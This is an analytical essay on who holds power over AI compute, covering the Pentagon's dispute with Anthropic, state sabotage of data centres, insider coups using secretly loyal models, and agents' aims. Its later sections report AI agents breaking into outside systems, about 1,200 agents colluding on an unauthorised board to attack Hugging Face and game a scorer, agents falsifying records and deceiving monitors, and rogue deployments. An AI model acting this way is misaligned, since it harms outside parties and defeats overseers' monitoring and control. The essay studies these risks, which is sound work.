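A government that can demand the owners' records can count compute well, but everyone else can only estimate it roughly. OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power its data centres had at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute still ranges from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity was an estimate in a leaked OpenAI memo.

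Suppliers would need to act together to cut a developer off from compute. The five richest developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so one that lost a supplier could look for chips elsewhere, although prices had already risen by about 30% in early 2026. Cutting off supply would also hinder large experiments more than small ones, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed either no more than eight H100s or very little calculation.

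One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The United States has relied on this concentration since 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips, though it has repeatedly changed which chips the rules cover. Developers have more choice among chip suppliers. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from four companies, so Nvidia alone couldn't stop it.

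Withholding new chips also works slowly, because the installed ones keep running, but the developer's share of the world's compute could still fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a developer with 9% of the world's compute that received no new chips for a year would end up with 3%.

All four properties therefore still hold to some degree in 2026. But they are properties of the chips, and a government that wants to stop a particular line of research also has to know what the chips are being used for.

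### What the Pentagon did to Anthropic

The American government came closest to using force against a leading developer in its dispute with Anthropic, though its actions did not target any chips. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

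Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of the dispute, taken from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

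The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In August, a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

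On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. A group of 17 former officials from both parties also urged this, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court was likely to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The Washington designation was still in force then, almost nine months after Hegseth made it. At the threefold yearly improvement that Barnett uses, the compute needed to train a given model would have fallen by more than half in that time.

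The restrictions cover the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for it, so Amazon and Google can still rent chips to Anthropic. A ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic would be far more dangerous to the company, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. Losing the Pentagon as a customer did much less harm, since the whole $200 million contract was worth about one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

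The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions, but neither side could get the other to give way. In Baldwin's terms, neither had power over the other on that issue.

### Promises and lawsuits

The White House has mostly sought developers' agreement. On September 29, 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's commitments are voluntary, and the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

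None of these deadlines involves closing a cluster. The auditors could still matter, because they might learn what the chips are used for, which outsiders can't tell from the size of a building. Whether they learn this will depend on what the standards require companies to show them.

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

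If the nonprofits won, the developers would have to stop the research or risk being held in contempt of court, so nobody would need to seize their chips. But the judge would have to define what counts as research. A company might say it was only improving its customer service model, which would use the same chips and much the same methods as the banned research. Dean and Larsen had trouble separating research from other uses of compute even in their own proposal, and the companies would have good reason to dispute the judge's definition. An appeal could take years, though a judge can sometimes order a temporary halt much sooner.

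### Sabotage by a rival state

A foreign government has no legal authority over an American cluster, but it may be able to damage one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a state races to build an AI far better than people at nearly everything, its rivals have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. They would be in danger if the state lost control of the AI, but also if it kept control, because it could use the AI against them.

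"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It describes how a state's attacks could escalate. The state would start by spying on the developer's messages and staff. It might then use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training data or make a training run turn out worse than expected. After that, it could openly attack the cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the data centre. The paper says bombing would probably be unnecessary, but adds that no one can currently defend a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

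Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that a large cluster is fragile, but it is much less certain that this fragility produces a stable standoff. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas a rival government would have to judge from outside when ordinary AI research had become an intolerable threat. It might act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over a harmless project if it acted on a rumour. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest inspections, agreed warnings and data centres far from cities. These measures can work only if governments agree on which projects are dangerous.

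Quiet sabotage is also difficult in practice, because an attack that did more damage would be harder to hide. Training runs are unpredictable, which would help to conceal an attack, but developers use scaling laws to predict how good a model should be, so a large shortfall would prompt them to investigate. A small shortfall might go unnoticed but would achieve little. The precedent cited for such sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and delayed the country's nuclear programme but didn't end it.

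If a government sabotaged a developer's research cluster, that would be strong evidence against the claim that research has no effect outside the company until outsiders use it. But the sabotage would not give the developer any power. A cluster that attracts saboteurs is a liability to its owner, and anyone who can credibly threaten it may be able to extract concessions.

### Who can afford to let go?

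A developer that rents its chips may be safer than it looks, because the governments and suppliers that could cut it off also need it. Pentagon analysts, for example, used Claude to examine intelligence through Palantir's Maven system, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that Claude was built into so many systems that the Pentagon missed its own deadline for removing it. The 180-day deadline passed on September 2, and the department had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October.

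The Pentagon did depend on Claude, and this gained Anthropic about a month. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called relying on a single model a mistake. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, though he had an obvious reason to praise the replacements. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to the lack of agents and email access on those systems.

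The Pentagon could leave one developer because others had models that were good enough. It would find it much harder to give up every leading model at once, as a general halt to development might eventually require. Dependence therefore protects the leading developers as a group better than it protects any one of them. Bessent's view that the United States can't pause while China continues protects them in the same way.

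Suppliers and lenders have a more direct stake. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $5 billion more, capefearadvisors reports. It will also lend Anthropic money through a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers the compute Anthropic is buying. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose a customer and reduce the value of its investment.

Anthropic needs its financiers too. PitchBook (2026) calculates that, before its public offering, the company had used $126.8 billion of capital without producing any cumulative free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment). But it now has enough cash and credit to withstand a dispute with one lender for quite a while.

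Lenders mainly need somebody to rent the chips. They would lose little from Anthropic's collapse if OpenAI took over the leases at the same price, but a lot if demand for AI fell everywhere. Who rents the chips could matter more as the industry becomes more concentrated. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow it a third faster than everyone else. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. At that point, a supplier that dropped one of them would have few other tenants of that size, and the developer would have few other suppliers with spare chips.

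The table compares some of the parties that could stop a developer's chips. The speeds are rough estimates because most of these powers are untested.

| Who | What they could do | How quickly | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | End its original lease to Anthropic | 90 days | Loss of about $15 billion a year |
| Amazon or Google | Cut off access in breach of contract | Hours | Damages, lost rent and their stakes in Anthropic |
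| US government | Forbid its contractors to supply a developer | Days to issue, months to enforce | Court challenges, fear of China, its own use of AI |
| A court | Order developers to stop certain research | Weeks for a temporary order, years for a final one | Evidence and a workable definition |
| A rival state | Damage a cluster or its power supply | Hours to months | Fear of retaliation |

The parties in this table that could act fastest would have to break a contract or risk a war, so they are unlikely to act in an ordinary dispute, though they might in an emergency. A government that believed a cluster was about to cause a catastrophe would care little about Amazon's rent, and cutting the power is technically easy.

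### What remains when the chips stop

Suppose a developer is 20 days into a 30-day training run on 50,000 chips when the owner turns them off. Developers regularly save the state of a run so that a broken chip doesn't ruin it. If the last save was an hour earlier, the shutdown destroys at most 50,000 of the 24 million chip-hours of work already done. The developer can resume on another cluster if it can find one and still has the saved files. To stop the model for good, the government would have to keep the developer away from every suitable cluster or seize every copy of those files.

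A finished model is harder to take away than compute. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. Companies also keep copies in several places. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude from their own data centres, for example, so closing one company's data centres would leave Claude running in the other two. If a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no government can recall it.

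Taking the chips away would still greatly reduce what the model could do, because running millions of copies takes many chips, even though copying the model is easy. By Epoch AI's memory estimates, a developer left with 10,000 H100-equivalents could run roughly 4,000 to 21,000 agents, while a million might have supported a hundred times as many. The developer would also have trouble serving customers and would have to give up its largest experiments.

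Once a discovery has been written down, people can use it without the chips that produced it. Turning off OpenAI's clusters would not remove its proofs from mathematicians' computers, and an attacker who had learned of a software flaw from a model could exploit it from an ordinary laptop. Researchers who knew which training methods had worked could take that knowledge to another company or country. Control over the data centers is therefore most useful before an experiment or training run finishes, when outsiders know least about what it will produce.

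## Who would hold the power: the company, a few insiders or its AI agents?

A researcher who leaves an AI developer keeps what she learned there, and another company may pay her well for it. An AI agent that ran the same experiments usually keeps nothing it could use elsewhere, because its work ends with its task. Research compute can therefore give a company power without giving any to the agent that uses it. Who benefits depends on who owns the compute, who has permission to use it, and how closely anyone checks what they do with it.

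### What the manager of a budget has

Suppose a city official manages a $10 million budget for parks. Contractors want the work, so she can get one to change a design or finish before summer. This is power in Baldwin's sense, with contractors as its domain and park work as its scope. But the money belongs to the city, so she can't put it in her own account or spend it on an election campaign, and the council can cut her budget next year. If a new park raises property values, the city collects the extra tax.

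The job still gives her a salary, contacts among the contractors and a reputation that may lead to a bigger budget elsewhere. If she is dishonest, she can favour a contractor who promises to hire her later. Cities use audits and competitive bidding to make this harder, since an owner can't watch every decision a manager makes.

An agent with a compute budget has the same kind of permission as a manager but fewer ways to profit from it. If its experiments bring in another $1 billion of revenue, the company gets the money and the employees' shares rise in value. The agent's run ends, and the next run starts from the same model with no share of the money. Staff who liked the results may give later agents larger budgets and check them less, which is the closest thing to a reward.

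| | Company | Chief executive | Manager of a compute budget | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides how to use the chips | Yes | Yes, under the board | Within the budget | Within the task |
| Can sell the capacity | Yes, if its contracts allow | On the company's behalf | No | No |
| Keeps the proceeds | Yes | Through pay and shares | Through pay | No |
| Keeps after losing the job | – | Shares, contacts, reputation | Contacts, reputation | Nothing, unless its notes or copies survive |

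These rules apply to people and agents who stay within their permissions. Someone who gets around the rules might gain much more, and senior insiders have the best chance of doing so because they write many of them.

### How insiders could take the gains for themselves

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people, or even one, might use AI to take over a state. The people most likely to try this are the leaders of AI developers, heads of state and military officials.

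A coup normally requires many people's cooperation. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson says the plotters' main task is to convince the army that they have already won, an idea he takes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own army, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters with a tenth of the army can succeed if they seize the radio station and announce that the generals support them, and nobody contradicts them. The other nine-tenths might all prefer the old government without knowing that the rest do too. In established democracies, soldiers expect each other to refuse to join a coup, which is one reason coups there are so rare.

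Forethought describes three ways AI could make the soldiers' consent unnecessary. In the first, which it calls singular loyalty, an institution openly replaces its staff with AI systems that put one leader's orders first. For example, an army facing a dangerous rival might hurry to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. If the head of state later gave an illegal order, no human soldiers would be left to refuse it.

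A chief executive who has replaced most of her researchers with obedient AI agents could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to her. That model could hide the same loyalty in its successor. Eventually, an army could buy a system built on one of these models, which would pass the army's tests and then wait for her order. Davidson told Filan that 10% of an army's AI systems might be enough, provided the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

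In the third route, exclusive access, a few people use models that are unavailable to anyone else to design weapons, hack into military systems or outmanoeuvre courts and political opponents. This doesn't require anyone to put AI into an army. Research compute matters most directly in this route. Forethought expects senior figures to have a lot of influence over how a developer allocates its compute, so they could assign chips to their own projects and end up with better capabilities than their colleagues.

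Forethought estimates that a developer might be able to run one to ten billion copies of a model by 2030, if models become as efficient as the human brain. Even one billion is 60 to 300 times the number of copies of leading models that a developer with a tenth of the world's AI memory could run by the end of 2027, based on Epoch AI's figures. But a few thousand copies might be enough for a plotter to replace the researchers who would otherwise have to know about the plan.

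### Who could stop the insiders?

Forethought acknowledges that all three routes require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Singular and secret loyalty also require governments or armies to rely heavily on AI, and no army is close to replacing its soldiers with it. Secret loyalty would also be hard to train into a model, since Anthropic still struggles to give its models a consistent character even when it works openly.

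An executive who wanted a secretly loyal model today would need skilled researchers to build it, and any of them could refuse or call a reporter. If AI agents did the research, she would need fewer accomplices, though the agents might also refuse. Forethought recommends training research agents to reject requests to insert secret loyalties, which would protect against the executive as long as she couldn't retrain them. It also recommends audits, but warns that the auditors may have weaker AI than the developer and too little access to the training data.

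The executive would also have to hide her use of the chips. One percent of Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending was about $100 million. At three dollars an hour, that would buy 33 million accelerator-hours, nearly enough for the 30-day training run in the first example. A project of that size would show up in a job log unless the executive could exempt her own jobs. Forethought therefore wants developers to tell outsiders how they use their compute, and to have security that works even against their own senior executives.

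Rivals are another obstacle. Exclusive access is worth less once other developers catch up, and Anthropic expected many to do so within a year. Forethought argues that a lead of a few months would matter much more once AI speeds up research. If progress is twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a six-month lead is worth a year at the old pace. That is a serious advantage, but probably not enough to defeat an army.

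A successful plotter would then have to run the country. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate. This would take far more automation than the coup itself, and most American businesses still weren't using AI in late 2026.

Exclusive access seems the closest of the three routes to current practice, because developers already keep their best models for staff and chosen partners. An insider could also use that access for something much smaller than a coup, such as learning a rival's weaknesses in advance. But a coup would turn control of compute into power over a whole population, on almost any matter, so even a small chance of one is worth preventing.

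Forethought's argument doesn't depend on whether developers can give AI the aims they want. If they can't, an executive might stage a coup with agents that only seem loyal and later lose power to them.

### Do the agents have aims of their own?

To gain lasting power from the compute they direct, agents would need four things: an aim that outlasts the task, enough freedom from review to pursue it, a way for many copies to work together, and the ability to keep what they gained after people found out. An agent with only some of these can still do a lot of damage.

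There is little evidence that AI agents have lasting aims. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

Several incidents at Anthropic fit this pattern. On July 30, the company disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic had found three such incidents by then and found a fourth in August. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it got into a security company's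 database.

During that incident, Mythos 5 also looked for money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for a phone number it needed. When it failed to get any, it found a free alternative. It seems to have sought the money to finish the exercise, whereas ROME's cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba did nothing for its tasks. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had goals beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to avoid oversight.

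In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but by September it had corrected this explanation, concluding that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to its aims, and a lack of stated ambition doesn't prove that it has none.

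In tests designed to provoke such behaviour, models sometimes pursue aims that nobody gave them. Anthropic describes cases in which models protected another model, tried to influence an evaluation or steered a human coworker. These cases show that a model can act against its instructions for reasons of its own, but they don't show that the same reasons would persist from one job to the next.

Ordinary training could also give a model a lasting aim. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explains the argument that training on difficult tasks teaches a model to want to succeed at its current task, and perhaps also to want abilities that would make it more successful in general. That second desire would outlast any particular task and could lead the model to want more compute. So far, the desire to finish a task can explain all the known incidents except perhaps the mining, which nobody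 has explained well.

### How much do people still check?

The second condition, freedom from review, has much more evidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), describes how developers are delegating research to agents. It distinguishes between doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The handoff will be complete when agents build their own successors without human involvement, which developers expect in 2027 or 2028, according to the report.

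Agents already do much of the work. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People are now the slow part of the process. Anthropic reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, a session could finish up to five times as fast, so a company that competes on speed has a strong reason to stop requiring human input.

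Human review has shrunk to a tiny share of transcripts. Each week at Anthropic, people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag. Since the monitors flag only one or two in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people read about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. For OpenAI's coding agents, they estimate that people read between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

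Automatic monitors check the remaining transcripts. METR tested the monitors by having a researcher spend several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model would. He disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but according to METR, they would have caught him almost immediately if they could also have read his notes. The best models of early 2026 had to work through hard problems in writing, so a monitor could read the equivalent of those notes. Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, adds that the researcher found the models comically bad at important parts of the process.

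A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident and found that those that review transcripts afterwards would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the model was in a simulation. A separate set of monitors that block actions as they happen caught the incident reliably.

People still set the broad direction of research and approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. But in one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people did little more than choose the direction. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an agent trusted with larger decisions could spend compute on improving its own hacking skills, or approve safety experiments that waste time. A human manager might also abuse a budget, but an agent could make thousands of decisions before anyone read one.

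Handing work to AI agents could also make insiders more powerful before it gives the agents power. People such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committee members currently make the final decisions. If they keep that authority while agents replace the staff below them, fewer people will know what the company is doing or be in a position to object.

### 1,200 agents on a message board

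The best evidence that agents can work together comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to isolate them from one another. Design mistakes made some of the exercises impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents began communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

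The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score, even on impossible exercises. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had never implemented the check they expected, so the answers they already had would have passed.

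The agents were surprisingly well organised. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while that agent was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of their work to others. Some agents agreed to experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing but that would give the group useful information. When the attack began, 533 agents were already well established on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but were inclined to help the others.

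This meets the third condition better than most people would have expected a year earlier. However, the agents already had a reason to cooperate, because they faced the same kind of exercise and the same scorer. They didn't have to agree on a political aim or divide anything valuable. They also sometimes interfered with each other, and during the period investigated they did not find the general method of cheating they were looking for.

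Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study this. They relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and its readings were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact their report. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained records that an agent had falsified. All the falsifications they noticed were small tests, but larger ones would have been harder to spot. An auditor who relies on agents' records would need a copy that the agents can't change.

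### What survives discovery?

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, about two days after the main attack began. By then, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. None of the 700 agents gained a job, an income or a bigger budget from the attack.

Still, some of what the agents built outlasted them. The message board kept its messages and tools when a run ended, so later agents could use what earlier ones had learned and continue their work. The agent that founded the board also had a designated successor. OpenAI has disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they compromised more of its own systems after July 13.

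METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority.

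The four companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without METR telling anyone, and they could redact private information about themselves. All four stayed until the end, but a company with more to hide might have left, so the result may not apply to other developers.

METR expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop within months, so it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It doesn't appear to have published a second report on the four developers by early December, and its work since the first exercise has mostly covered Anthropic alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes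 (2026) had only Anthropic's own internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review.

The February result is therefore still the best public estimate for the industry, but agents have taken on much more of Anthropic's research since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Agents in December could perhaps keep more than agents in February could.

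### Power or only reach?

Agents have affected people outside their companies several times without gaining anything obvious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and accessed data that should have required permission or payment. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

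Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and describes their real-world impact as minimal. Other incidents affected people more directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without its usual safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

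It helps to call the ability to affect outside systems "reach" and to keep "power" for getting people to do things. A false tip that reaches a police department would change what a detective did if he followed it up, but nothing suggests that Claude wanted him to do anything. The agents could run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, but they never used that access to demand anything of its staff.

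People did change their behaviour because of the incidents. Anthropic paused some training, though neither it nor OpenAI stopped developing new models (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). After the October cases, Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). On September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president argued that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). By then, two members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to turn off their models quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten, though, it might be too soon to credit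 the break-in for Washington's new interest.

Susan Strange thought unintended effects should count as power, and by that standard the agents had a good deal of it. By Baldwin's definition they had hardly any over people, because these responses served none of the agents' aims and mostly left later agents with less freedom. They had more power over each other, since the leading agents on the message board got others to risk their own tasks, which the others would presumably not have done alone.

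The company also answers for what its agents do. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The agents had no money or legal standing, so the consequences of their two days inside Hugging Face fell on OpenAI, which would also have received the profits from their research.

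In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators is less reassured by how little the agents gained and calls the attack a major warning shot, possibly the last. The agents failed partly because their runs ended and Hugging Face shut them out, and neither obstacle depends on what the agents want. Both obstacles would be much weaker for agents that could keep running elsewhere. Those agents would still need a reason to keep running elsewhere, and that condition has the thinnest public evidence.
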